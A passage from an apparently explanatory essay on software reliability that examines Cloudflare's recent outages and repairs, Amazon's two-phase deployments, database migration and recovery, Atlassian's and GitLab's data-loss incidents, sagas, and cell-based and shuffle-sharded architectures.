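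A firewall rule selects requests and applies an action to them, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs another set of rules, and Cloudflare used it to run test rules on live traffic. To disable the test rules, engineers applied the firewall's kill switch to the "execute" rule that ran them. They followed the standard procedure, and the switch had worked in several earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on an "execute" rule before.

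The switch correctly skipped the rule. The firewall then ran some older code, which in simplified form was:

```
if rule.action is "execute":
    rule.execute.results = results of the other rules
```

Because the firewall had skipped the rule, `rule.execute` did not exist. The code tried to store results in it anyway, which caused an error, and the server returned an error page instead of the website. The bug had existed for years, but only this combination of switch and action could trigger it.

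The outage affected customers who were still on the older proxy and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic Cloudflare served. The newer proxy, which had crashed in November, did not have this bug.

The change went out at 08:47 and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, but they did not start reversing the change until 09:11. The configuration system spread the reversal in one minute, as quickly as it had spread the fault, and the outage ended at 09:12, after about 25 minutes. Most of that time was the 21 minutes between declaring the incident and starting the reversal.

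Operators rarely use kill switches, so ordinary traffic does little to test the code behind them. Cloudflare's past successes were evidence only that the switch worked on the kinds of rule it had been used on before. Full testing would have taken little work, because Cloudflare's post names four actions, each with the switch on or off, which makes eight combinations.

Using a kill switch is also a configuration change, and outside an emergency, operators can stage it like any other. The tool had to be off only where the larger limit was already in place, so engineers could probably have released the two changes together. If they had started with 1% of servers, 28% of requests on those servers would have failed, which is easy to detect but amounts to only about 0.28% of Cloudflare's traffic.

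After the November outage, Cloudflare had promised to add more global kill switches, among other repairs. They are still worth having despite the December outage, since a red button ended most of Google's June outage within two hours. But each new switch adds code that needs testing before an emergency.

### Locked-out tools and circular dependencies

Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, including Access, which checks employees' identities before letting them into a company's applications. In November, Access relied on Workers KV, which relied on the proxy that was crashing. Engineers might therefore have needed a working proxy to log in to the tools they would use to repair it, a problem known as a circular dependency.

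People already logged in through Access kept their sessions, but most new logins failed until 13:05, when engineers routed Workers KV around the newer proxy. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), which describes the repair program that followed the outages, reports that security systems kept staff from tools they needed in both November and December, but doesn't specify how many minutes this added.

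Customers had a similar problem. The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard used a Cloudflare product called Turnstile to check that visitors were human. When Turnstile failed, customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings unless they had API credentials. After the good file was in place, so many people tried to log in at once that the dashboard slowed down again, from 14:40 to 15:30.

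Some customers restored service by changing their DNS records, which tell browsers where to find a website, so that traffic went straight to their own servers. ThousandEyes saw these changes begin at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. The social network X bypassed Cloudflare at around 13:40 and became reachable again, but network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds because requests traveled much farther. Customers who bypassed Cloudflare also lost its protection against bots. Those who managed their DNS records in the Cloudflare dashboard might not have been able to log in to make the change.

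Cloudflare had a similar outage on July 2, 2019, when a new firewall rule used so much processing power that it took down the network. Firewall rules skipped most of the company's staged rollout so that they could counter new attacks quickly (Willison, *12th July 2019*, 2019). Cloudflare had released the rule in a mode that only simulated blocking, but its servers still had to run the rule (Surfing Complexity, *Contributors, mitigators & risks*, 2019). Staff proposed using a "global terminate" switch to disable the firewall worldwide, but according to Cloudflare (2019), they couldn't log in to the control panel because its Access service was down.

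### Staged rollouts for configuration

After the December outage, Cloudflare put other work on hold for a program it called "Code Orange: Fail Small". It aimed to finish by the end of March 2026 and announced on May 1 that the program was complete.

The main fix extends health-mediated deployment, Cloudflare's name for a staged rollout with automatic health checks, from software to configuration. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, describes how this works for software. Each team chooses measurements and limits for its service, for example that fewer than 0.1% of requests may return a certain error over any ten minutes. The system then continues the rollout, pauses it or restores the old version. It also replays measurements from past incidents to see how quickly it would have detected them with these limits.

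A limit like this would have been sensitive enough in December. If 28% of requests on the first servers started failing, the ten-minute error rate would pass 0.1% after about two seconds (0.28 × 2.1/600 ≈ 0.001). Collecting the data from the servers would take longer, but the rollout could still have stopped well before it reached the whole network.

Cloudflare built a tool called Snapstone to apply this method to configuration. It packages a change, releases it gradually and reverses it automatically if the service's health declines. Teams could stage configuration before, but it took so much work that they did so inconsistently. With Snapstone, a team can define any piece of configuration as a unit to stage, including a data file like November's or a control flag like December's.

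This relies on teams recognizing which settings are dangerous, and few people would have considered the switch for an unused test tool dangerous. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, but doesn't list the exceptions.

Files that change often are harder to roll out in stages. If Cloudflare still produced a feature file every five minutes and each took 30 minutes to reach every server, six versions would be spreading at once. Engineers might then struggle to tell which version had caused a fault, the problem Google warns of with overlapping canaries. In a different configuration system, Cloudflare also found that each halted rollout blocked other deployments until a person worked out the cause.

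### Failing stale, open or closed

Cloudflare also changed what its programs do when they receive configuration they can't use. For Bot Management, the three main choices are:

| Response | Effect on a request | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fail stale | Score it using the last good file | Missing the newest bots |
| Fail open | Let it through without a score | Letting in bots of every kind |
| Fail closed | Reject it | Blocking real visitors |

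Cloudflare now prefers to fail stale, which means using an old configuration file when the new one is unusable. If there is no usable old file, Bot Management fails open and lets traffic through, because letting some bots in does less harm than taking websites down. Cloudflare decides for each of its other products whether reduced service is better than none. A login check, like Google's permission checks, should usually fail closed and deny access.

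Failing stale would probably have prevented most of the November outage even without a staged rollout, because each server would have rejected the oversized file and kept the previous one. The fallback value also matters. The older proxy kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots could shut people out.

Old data can also help when the fault is in another organization's system. On May 5, 2026, the organization that runs Germany's .de domain published faulty security signatures, which made millions of domains unreachable. Cloudflare says its public DNS service reduced the effect by continuing to return older answers.

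But old data may be dangerous if the update was meant to remove something. If a company dismisses an employee and a server rejects the new list of permitted users, the old list will still let that person in. A server that keeps using old data may also look healthy for weeks, so operators need an alarm for outdated data.

None of these responses would catch a file that is readable but wrong, such as one that makes the model score ordinary customers as bots. Cloudflare would still need staged rollouts to find such faults before they reached everyone.

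The company has also written coding rules to prevent similar crashes, and uses AI tools to check new code against them. After the December outage, it noted that languages with strong type systems, such as Rust, prevent the kind of error that caused it. The proxy that crashed in November was written in Rust, but its programmers had used a command called `unwrap`, which stops the program if an operation has failed. The new rules ban `unwrap` from almost all code outside tests. Cloudflare says the rules would have stopped both faults during code review, though it is harder to show that they will stop new ones.

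### Customer cohorts and emergency access

Cloudflare has begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, an arrangement similar to cells. Workers, the service that runs customers' own programs, has one copy that serves only free customers. Cloudflare releases new versions to that copy first and to the most critical groups last. Over seven days, it started more than 50 of these releases, often before earlier ones had finished.

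A faulty change should now reach only a small share of free customers before the system rolls it back. Free customers therefore act as the canary for paying ones, but this can't catch faults in features that only paying customers use.

Cloudflare changed its break-glass access, the emergency permission to bypass normal access controls, to deal with circular dependencies. Previously, only a handful of people had this access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare created backup ways to log in to 18 important services and wrote emergency scripts. On April 7, 2026, more than 200 staff practiced using them in an engineering-wide drill.

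Wider emergency access increases security risk, because an attacker might use any additional route around the normal checks. Cloudflare says it will keep its security requirements, but doesn't describe how it limits or monitors the new routes. The drill is still useful evidence, because nobody can be sure that an emergency login or a kill switch works until it has been tested.

### Later outages

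Cloudflare's repair work caused another outage on February 20, 2026. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. Staff used to remove the addresses by hand when a customer asked, and Cloudflare wanted to automate this risky work.

Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the new task was supposed to request only the address blocks waiting for deletion. It sent the filter's name, "pending_delete", without a value, so the server ignored the filter and returned every block. The task then began deleting them all.

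The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that pace it would have withdrawn all of them in a little over three hours. The task had no automatic health check between steps, so its gradual pace protected the remaining three-quarters of the blocks only because a person noticed in time.

Stopping the task did not restore the blocks. Customers could bring many back through the dashboard, but the task had also deleted the settings that connected about 300 of them to Cloudflare's services. According to the post's timeline, engineers finished restoring those at 23:03, 5 hours and 7 minutes after the first withdrawals, though the same post gives the total as 6 hours and 7 minutes. Cloudflare was building a system to restore saved copies of these settings quickly, but it was not yet in use. Cloudflare also promised a circuit breaker to stop any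 process that withdrew addresses too fast or too widely.

Cloudflare's list of outage posts shows no post-mortem for a new outage that Cloudflare caused between the May announcement and late October 2026, but the company has had smaller incidents since May. A fault in some websites' security certificates caused connection failures from May 31 to June 3, and Tech Times reports that the same kind of fault returned on June 5. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026) reports 59 minutes of dashboard problems on June 12. Albeu's *Cloudflare rikthen funksionimin e panelit të administrimit përpara Black Friday* reports more dashboard problems on November 26, the day before Black Friday. In both dashboard incidents, Cloudflare kept delivering customers' websites, but some customers could not change their settings.

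Outage counts vary widely with the definition of an outage. International Business Times' *Cloudflare Down?* (2026) cites a tracking service that recorded 76 Cloudflare outages in 30 days. The article covers a day when Cloudflare said it had no significant disruption.

The absence of another global outage is weak evidence that the repairs work. Cloudflare says no outage between July 2019 and November 2025 stopped most of its core traffic. If such outages happen at random about once every 76 months, the chance of having none in the six months from May to October is about 92%, even without repairs. A count of the bad configuration changes that Snapstone has stopped at an early stage would be better evidence, but the May announcement doesn't include one.

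## Data that reverting code cannot restore: Amazon's two-phase method and Atlassian's 2022 deletion

Operators can reinstall an old version of a program from a saved copy, but this doesn't restore data that the newer version changed or deleted. For example, after Cloudflare's engineers stopped their faulty address task in February 2026, they still had to rebuild the settings it had deleted.

How hard the repair is depends on what the new version did to the data. It may have written valid data that the old version can't read. Operators can prevent this by releasing the change in the right order. It may have written wrong values, which the old version will treat as correct. Or it may have deleted data, in which case operators need another copy.

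### Two-phase deployment

Amazon finds that the most common obstacle to a rollback is a change of protocol, the format or rules that servers use to store and exchange data. AWS's article on rollback safety gives the example of a new version that starts compressing the files it saves, which the old version can't decompress. This can cause problems even before a rollback, because during a rolling deployment, servers still on the old version may need files that updated servers have just written.

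AWS's main example is a service that stores its data in XML and needs to switch to JSON, another text format. Its engineers split the change into two releases, called Prepare and Activate:

| Version | Reads | Writes | After a rollback to the version before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | XML | XML | – |
| Prepare | XML and JSON | XML | The original can read everything, because all the data is still XML |
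| Activate | XML and JSON | JSON | Prepare can read everything, in either format |

Engineers can safely reverse either release alone, but once a server has written any JSON, they can't safely reverse both, because the original version can't read those records. Amazon therefore usually waits a few days between the two releases, to be reasonably sure it won't need the original again. If a fault in the Prepare version appears only after the second release, engineers have to roll forward or convert the JSON records back to XML.

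The method also depends on the Prepare version reaching every server. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy. If a tool accepts 95 servers out of 100 and traffic is evenly spread, about 5% of requests for JSON records will then fail. Knight Capital made the same oversight when it missed a server, with far more damage. Sandeep Pokkunuri, who wrote the AWS article, once coordinated a protocol change across a huge number of DynamoDB servers, and after each phase he checked that every server had the new version.

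After Activate, the software must still be able to read XML until engineers have rewritten all the old records in JSON, a process called backfilling.

A protocol change can cause an outage without changing stored data. In another AWS example, two servers send each other a short message, called a heartbeat, every five seconds, and each closes the connection if no heartbeat arrives in that time. An engineer changes the interval to ten seconds. During the deployment, updated servers send heartbeats every ten seconds, but the old servers wait only five and drop the connections. Rolling back drops more connections because it recreates the same mix of versions.

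In the two-phase method, engineers first set all servers to wait ten seconds while still sending every five. Once every server has that change, they set the servers to send every ten. To undo the change, they first return all servers to sending every five seconds, and only then to waiting five.

Some changes don't need two phases. Suppose the online shop's new version adds a gift message to each order. An old server that updates the delivery address might save only the fields it recognizes, which would erase the message. Where feasible, Amazon's programs keep unknown fields when they save a record, so old and new versions can share the data.

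Engineers have trouble spotting these problems by reading code, so Amazon tests for them. It installs the new version on about half the servers in a test environment, then on the rest, and then rolls back in the same steps. Each stage lasts long enough for every kind of request and background job to run at least once. Earlier tests had missed faults because the old and new versions never ran side by side the way they do in the live system. One test environment had a single server for each service, and another updated all its servers at once.

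### Changing a database schema

A database's schema defines its tables and columns, and engineers can change it in much the same way. They first expand the schema to hold both the old and new forms of the data, then migrate the data and the programs that use it, and finally contract the schema by removing the old form. Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* credits the idea to Joshua Kerievsky, who explained it in a 2010 talk. In the middle of the process, programs write every change in both forms, which Hodgson (2023) calls a dual write.

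Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) applies the method to a table of users in which engineers want to replace the column `Name` with `FirstName` and `LastName`. It has six phases, and the last column below adds whether operators could return to the original software, which uses only `Name`:

| Phase | Change | Is the original software still safe? |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Add the two new columns, empty | Yes |
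| 2 | Write to both old and new columns | Yes |
| 3 | Fill in the new columns for existing users | Yes |
| 4 | Read from the new columns | Yes |
| 5 | Stop writing to `Name` | No, because `Name` is going out of date |
| 6 | Delete `Name` | No, because the column is missing |

Microsoft calls the deletion in phase 6 the irreversible step, but engineers can no longer safely return straight to the original software once phase 5 begins. If Ana Silva becomes Ana Costa the day after that, the original software will still show her as Silva. Engineers can go back to the phase 4 software, which reads the new columns, or rebuild `Name` from those columns before going back further. Rebuilding works here because the new columns contain nearly everything the old one did. If the shop had replaced exact delivery times with dates, only a backup would still have the times.

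Going back to the original software during phases 2 to 4 also causes a problem, because that software updates only `Name` and the new columns start to go out of date. Microsoft's script for phase 3 fills in only rows where a new column is empty, so it would skip the out-of-date rows when engineers tried again. They would have to find and refresh those rows first.

Phase 2 has to come before phase 3 because otherwise a user who registered just after the script finished would have nothing in the new columns. The script updates the table 1,000 rows at a time, since a single large update can lock rows that customers need. Reports, exports and other programs may also use `Name`. Blocking access to the column would reveal them but also break them. Microsoft advises looking for them in records of recent database queries.

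AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* recommends that teams decide in advance when they may fix a fault by rolling forward. For a schema change, phase 5 is a sensible cutoff.

Microsoft's sample code for phase 2 also illustrates how a migration can write wrong data. Its first line builds `Name` from the first and last names already in the record, and the next two lines then store the new ones. If a user's new columns were still empty, the code as printed would replace that user's `Name` with a single space. Microsoft notes that real implementations will vary. The correct name would survive in the new columns, but with other kinds of wrong data, nothing in the live database shows what the right value was.

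### Restoring a database to an earlier time

Operators usually repair wrong data through point-in-time recovery, combining a full backup with a record of later changes to rebuild the database as it was at a chosen moment. How much data they lose depends mainly on how soon they find the fault.

Suppose the shop releases a new version at 10:00, and a bug in it starts overwriting customers' saved addresses. By the time staff find the fault at 14:00, 200 addresses are wrong and the shop has taken 400 valid orders. Restoring the whole database to its 10:00 state would recover the addresses but delete the orders. The payment provider would still have a record of the charges, and customers would still have their confirmation emails, but the shop would have no record of what they had paid for.

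More frequent backups would not help much. An operator's recovery point objective (RPO) is the longest period of recent data it is prepared to lose. A shop with an RPO of one minute could restore its database to 13:59, but that copy would already contain nearly all the wrong addresses. To remove them, the shop would have to restore the database to its state before the fault began and lose four hours of data, or eight if it made backups only at 06:00 each day. More frequent backups could prevent the extra four-hour loss, but the shop would have to detect the fault sooner to lose less than four hours.

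Staff can avoid losing the orders by restoring the 10:00 copy to a separate database and copying across only the 200 addresses. But if one of those customers had corrected her address at 11:00, the copy would overwrite her correction. Staff would have to work out the right time to restore each record to. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in its book on running large services, describes this problem. According to the chapter, no system yet restores different items to different times across several kinds of database while meeting strict targets for speed and cost.

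Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries. The most common user-visible problems were deleted data and broken links between records, both caused by software bugs. The hardest cases were small-scale corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks or months after the release. A bug that deletes ten rows a minute removes about 200,000 in two weeks. If the operator keeps backups for only one week, none of them will contain all the missing rows. Google suggests keeping frequent snapshots for a few days and cheaper, less frequent copies for longer.

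### How Atlassian deleted 883 sites

Atlassian makes the work-tracking program Jira and the document tool Confluence. On April 5, 2022, its engineers ran a script to remove an old app, but the script deleted everything that 775 customers kept on its cloud service. Atlassian (2022) is an unusually detailed post-mortem of the deletion.

Each customer has one or more sites, and a site holds all the Atlassian products the customer uses there. The app, Insight, had become part of another product, so Atlassian wanted to remove the leftover copies. The team that requested the work was supposed to supply the identifier of each copy of the app but supplied the identifiers of the sites instead. The deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier and gave no warning about whether it was about to delete an app or a site.

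Atlassian had checked the script in three ways. A colleague reviewed it, but focused on which interface it called and how. Engineers ran it in a test environment, where the customers' identifiers did not exist. They then ran it on 30 live sites, and it removed the app from each one without side effects. This last run was in effect a canary, but it used correct identifiers that the team had collected before the misunderstanding, so it did not test the faulty list.

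Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, described a second mistake in a blog post published during the outage. The script could either mark something for deletion, which left it recoverable, or delete it permanently. iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* quotes Viswanath as saying that staff ran it in the wrong mode as well as with the wrong list, and TechRadar also reports his account of the two modes. Atlassian's post-mortem doesn't mention the mode, but the mode may matter more than the wrong identifiers, because a site only marked for deletion would have been much easier to restore.

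The script deleted the sites one after another from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC, about 38 a minute. The first customer complained at 07:46. If it ran at a steady pace, the script had deleted about 300 sites by then, and almost 600 were still intact. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions followed a standard procedure. Staff declared a major incident at 08:17, after the script had finished, and connected it to the script at 08:53. Pausing after the first site to check that it still opened could have limited the damage to one customer.

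### Why the restoration took two weeks

Atlassian had working backups of everything. It restored the first customers on April 8 and the last on April 18.

Atlassian could return any single data store to an earlier time, or rebuild all its customers in a new environment. It had no quick way to put several hundred customers back into the live system, because each data store held records from many customers. Suppose 100 customers share a database and the script has deleted one of them. Restoring the database to its earlier state would bring that customer back, but would also erase everything the other 99 had done since. Engineers instead had to extract each deleted customer's records from the backup and insert them into the live database. They had to repeat this for many other data stores, because a site's user accounts, attachments, settings and product data are all in different stores.

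Atlassian had a procedure for restoring one site at a time, and began by automating it. On April 9, when it was clear that this would take three weeks, engineers proposed another:

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Site identifier | New | Original |
| Steps | About 70, mostly in sequence | More than 30, mostly in parallel |
| Time | About 48 hours for a batch of sites | About 12 hours for a site |
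| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |
| Share of affected users | 53% | 47% |

The first method created a new site with a new identifier. Many systems had stored the old identifier in their records, so engineers had to find and change it everywhere, including in apps from other companies. The second method recreated the deleted records under their original identifiers, which removed more than half of the steps. Because engineers changed methods partway through, they also had to rewrite scripts and test the new procedure while the old one was still in use.

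The script had also deleted the customers' site addresses and the names of their administrators. Atlassian's support form required a valid site address, so most of the affected customers couldn't use it, and Atlassian needed days to assemble a reliable list of people to contact. It also underestimated the number of affected customers at first, at about 400. More than 450 support engineers eventually helped check the restored sites.

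Atlassian lost very little data. Engineers restored the main data stores to the same point, five minutes before the deletions, so that records in different stores would match. For 57 customers restored early on, staff used some older backups by mistake, but an audit found the gaps and Atlassian later recovered the missing data. It therefore met its RPO of one hour, but it missed its recovery time objective (RTO), the target for how soon customers get their data back.

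### GitLab's backups in January 2017

GitLab, whose service stores code and tracks software projects, had the opposite problem when it lost its main database on January 31, 2017. The database was simple to restore, but most of the backups didn't exist. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains how this happened.

GitLab kept a standby database server that continuously copied changes from the main one. Heavy load that evening broke the copying. To restart it, engineers had to empty the standby's data directory, but at about 23:30 UTC one of them ran the deletion command on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, after it had removed about 300 GB.

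GitLab could not restore from the standby because engineers had already wiped it. It thought it was also exporting the database to Amazon's storage service every day, but every recent export had failed. The export program was built for version 9.2 of the database, and GitLab was running version 9.6. The system sent an email about each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked the right authentication. GitLab had not turned on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers because it assumed its other backups were enough.

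GitLab recovered most of the data from a snapshot that an engineer had taken at 17:20 for an unrelated test. Without it, the newest copy would have been almost a day old. The snapshot was on slow disks in another region, so copying it back took about 18 hours. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, including at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 new user accounts. Customers' code was stored separately and survived. Before reopening, engineers raised the database's numbering by 100,000 so that new records would not reuse the numbers of lost ones.

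Nobody at GitLab had been responsible for testing the backups. GitLab began taking hourly snapshots, set up a public page to monitor its exports, and planned automatic tests that would restore them. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* also recommends testing recovery from both lost and corrupted data. Teams at Google set a target for how soon data must be available again and practice meeting it, which they can do only if the backup works.

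### Soft deletes, delayed deletes and separate copies

With a soft delete, a program marks data as deleted and hides it, but keeps it recoverable for a set period. If the shop soft-deletes a customer's account, its programs ignore the account, and a background job erases it 30 days later. Until then, staff can restore the account by removing the mark. Arvind and Liu, two engineers at Netflix, contrast this with a hard delete, which removes data by direct command, and with expiry times, after which the database removes data automatically. Google treats soft deletion as the first layer of protection against accidental loss, ahead of backups.

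After its outage, Atlassian promised to allow only soft deletes of customer data and to try each deletion on its own sites before extending it to customers in stages. It also said staff would have to test restoring the data before deleting it. In an August update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services that could delete whole sites and products.

In November, Atlassian (2022) announced delayed deletion, which would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it. Users would lose access as soon as the site was suspended, so they could report a mistake while the data still existed. If the site kept working during those 14 days, they would not notice the mistake until the data was gone.

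Atlassian was slower to practice a mass restoration. In August it planned to simulate, by the end of the year, a deletion as large as April's. By November its teams had talked through one in a tabletop exercise and scheduled the hands-on simulation for the following quarter.

Soft deletes have limits. The shop may be legally required to erase a customer's data promptly, and keeping it for 30 days gives thieves longer to steal it. A soft delete doesn't protect against a program that overwrites data instead of deleting it. It also fails if staff or software can easily delete data permanently, as Atlassian's script could.

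For those cases operators need backups that are separate from the live data. Google warns against treating replication, the automatic copying of changes between databases, as a backup. A replica protects the shop's data if a machine is destroyed, but if someone deletes the orders table, the replica deletes it too, probably within seconds. An export to a file avoids that problem, but if the export and the database share a file system, a fault in it could destroy both. Google therefore recommends storing copies on different kinds of equipment. More independent copies are generally slower to make, so the safest copy is usually also the oldest. In Google's illustration, a change reaches a replica in seconds, an export takes 40 minutes and a full backup of the file system takes hours.

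### Compensating actions and sagas

Restoring a database does not undo anything outside it. If a shop has charged a card or shipped a parcel, it needs a compensating action, such as a refund or a return.

Database research has a formal version of this idea. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. A long transaction delays others by holding on to data they need. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga. The system guarantees that either all the short transactions finish or compensating transactions make up for the ones that did.

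At the shop, a saga for one order might reserve the goods, charge the customer's card, book a courier and send the parcel. If no courier is available, the shop refunds the card and then releases the goods, working backward through the completed steps. This nearly restores the original state, but the customer's bank statement still shows a charge and a refund. Another customer may also have seen "sold out" while the goods were on hold and bought them elsewhere. arc42, a guide to software design, points out that every compensation leaves such traces.

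Sometimes the program should retry the failed step and continue, which AWS calls forward recovery, instead of going backward. If the courier's website is briefly down, the shop should try again before refunding the customer. Retrying a charge could take the money twice, because the first attempt may have succeeded even though the confirmation never arrived. The shop can prevent this by attaching the order number to each charge, so that the payment provider recognizes a repeat.

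Some steps have no adequate compensation. In its guide to compensating transactions, Microsoft advises designers to identify these steps and place them after all the critical checks. Microsoft calls the point of no return in a saga the pivot. The program can still compensate for its earlier steps until it passes the pivot, but every step after that must be one it can safely retry until it succeeds.

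For the shop, the pivot is handing over the parcel, so the shop should check the address, the payment and the stock before the courier arrives. Atlassian's script permanently deleted sites without making such checks first, so nothing would have revealed the wrong identifiers until a customer tried to open a deleted site.

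## Amazon Route 53: cells and shuffle sharding

Besides repairing damage with backups and refunds, operators can limit in advance how many customers a single fault can affect, whether the cause is a bad release, a flood of traffic or a mistake by staff. AWS uses two main designs for this. The first divides a service into cells, each a separate copy that serves one group of customers. The second, shuffle sharding, gives each customer a different small combination of servers. AWS invented shuffle sharding for Route 53, its internet address service.

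### What a cell contains

AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. Suppose the online shop starts hosting websites for 1,000 other retailers on 30 servers. If every server handles every retailer's requests, one fault may affect all 1,000. The shop could instead divide the servers into ten cells, each with three servers, its own database and 100 retailers. A fault that stays inside one cell would then affect 10% of the retailers.

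A router in front of the cells reads a customer identifier, such as an account number, from each request and passes the request to that customer's cell. The control plane creates cells and assigns new customers to them. If the router keeps the assignments in memory, it can continue working when the control plane fails.

Every cell depends on the router, so AWS wants it to do as little as possible. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that a complicated method of finding the right cell only moves the problem to the system that does the finding. One simple method is to divide a retailer's account number by the number of cells and use the remainder to choose the cell. But if the shop adds an 11th cell, about 91% of its retailers get a different remainder and have to move. As a compromise, the shop can sort retailers into thousands of fixed groups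 and keep a short table of which cell serves each group. Adding the 11th cell then moves only about 9% of retailers.

Ideally, cells share no databases and never call each other, because a fault in anything two cells share can stop both. Each cell has a maximum size, and the service grows by adding cells. Engineers can therefore test a cell at full load and beyond, which would cost too much for a whole large service.

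Dividing a service into cells doesn't by itself reduce average downtime. If each of the ten cells fails for one hour a year, every retailer still has an hour of downtime, though not all at the same time. AWS argues that small, well-tested cells also fail less often and recover faster, but gives no measurements to support this.

### Releasing a change cell by cell

Cells give a staged rollout more steps. Suppose a service has 20 equal regions, each with three Availability Zones, ten cells in each zone and three servers in each cell:

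| Part of the service with the new version | Share of all requests |
|---|---:|
| One server | 0.06% |
| One cell | 0.17% |
| One zone | 1.7% |
| One region | 5% |
| Later waves of several regions | Up to 100% |

One of the rules AWS considers most important is never to change several zones in a region at the same time. A customer who runs copies of a program in two zones therefore has some protection from a bad AWS change, as well as from a power failure.

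The first cell can act as a canary, and AWS suggests giving it test traffic and other non-critical work. Since cells don't share databases, a faulty canary cell is less likely to slow the control group too, which would hide the difference between them. But each cell has different customers, so the canary and control groups may not be well matched.

Teams also have to release changes to settings and data one cell at a time. Otherwise, one faulty record can crash every copy of a service, as happened at Google in June 2025.

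### Deriving the 28 combinations

Some customers send a poison request, which crashes any server that tries to process it. Suppose a service has eight servers and any of them can handle any customer. The request crashes the first server, and each retry by the customer's software crashes another until the whole service is down.

With four fixed pairs of servers, the poison request can crash only one pair, but a quarter of the customers depend on that pair. In AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, the engineer Colm MacCárthaigh explains how to do better with the same eight servers by letting the pairs overlap. The number of possible pairs is

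8 × 7 / 2 = 28.

Suppose the harmful customer uses servers 1 and 4. Another customer's pair shares neither of them if both its servers come from the other six, which gives 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. It shares exactly one if it combines server 1 or 4 with one of the other six, which gives 2 × 6 = 12. Only one pair shares both. If the operator assigns pairs at random, the chances for any other customer are:

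| Servers shared with the harmful customer | Four fixed pairs | Shuffle sharding |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3/4 (75%) | 15/28 (54%) |
| One | 0 | 12/28 (43%) |
| Both | 1/4 (25%) | 1/28 (4%) |

*Shuffle Sharding*, an earlier AWS article by MacCárthaigh, gives 56 combinations of two servers out of eight instead of 28. It counts servers 1 and 4 separately from servers 4 and 1, although two customers with those assignments would share both servers. For the same reason, it gives 1,680 combinations of four servers out of eight instead of 70.

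### Why clients have to retry

Shuffle sharding helps only if a customer's software tries its other server when the first one fails. Suppose it doesn't, and each customer's requests are split evenly between two servers. After servers 1 and 4 crash, the 12/28 of customers who share one server lose half their requests, and the 1/28 who share both lose everything. The total loss is

(12/28 × 1/2) + 1/28 = 1/4,

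exactly the same as with fixed pairs. Without retries, shuffle sharding has only spread the failures over 46% of customers instead of 25%. With retries, the 43% who share one server can all get through on their other one, and only 4% are cut off.

The six remaining servers need spare capacity for those retries, which in this example raise each server's traffic by about 29%. But in an ordinary failure of one server, shuffle sharding needs less spare capacity than fixed pairs do. In a fixed pair, the surviving server's traffic doubles. With shuffle sharding and all 28 pairs in equal use, the other seven servers share the failed server's traffic, and each carries 14% more.

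Retries also work only if the customer's software can detect the failure. If a server returns a wrong answer, nothing prompts the software to try another server.

### Route 53's four name servers

Route 53 answers DNS queries, which computers send to find a website's IP address. AWS built it because customers wanted to use other AWS services at the top level of their domains, such as "example.com" instead of "www.example.com". To support this, AWS had to host the domains' DNS records itself.

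MacCárthaigh traces the design to the cost of defending servers against floods of traffic from attackers (denial-of-service attacks), not to an outage. Equipment that could filter attack traffic for every domain would have cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the launch by months. AWS wanted to spend money defending only the domains that were under attack, so it had to keep an attack on one customer from affecting the rest.

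Route 53 has 2,048 virtual name servers, which AWS can move between physical machines, and assigns four to each domain. The number of ways to choose four from 2,048 is

2,048 × 2,047 × 2,046 × 2,045 / 24 ≈ 731 billion,

which agrees with AWS's figure of 730 billion. AWS also makes sure that no two domains share more than two name servers. If someone attacks one domain, every other domain therefore has at least two name servers outside the attack, and AWS can move the target to capacity reserved for attacks.

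Route 53 can use only some of the 730 billion combinations. According to AWS's *A Case Study in Global Fault Isolation*, it divides its name servers into four groups, called stripes, and gives each domain one server from each stripe. If the stripes are equal, this leaves 512⁴, or about 69 billion, combinations. The rule against sharing three servers lowers the limit much further, to at most 512³, or about 134 million, domains, because each set of three servers can then belong to only one domain. About 99.2% of random pairs of domains would still have no name server in common.

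DNS suits this design because resolvers already retry. These are programs that internet providers and companies run to query a domain's name servers for their users, and they try another server if one doesn't reply. Each Route 53 location typically serves one stripe, so a resolver that can't reach one location has three other name servers elsewhere. AWS accepts that some of those will be farther away and slower. It found that about 80% of resolvers settle on the fastest name server, so most users rarely notice the slower ones.

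### Bad requests and bad releases

Shuffle sharding contains a harmful request because it goes only to the sender's servers. But a bad change can reach every server, in which case customers who retry hit the same fault. In the eight-server example, a version that crashes cuts off no customers when it is on one server, 21% when it is on four, and all of them when it is on all eight.

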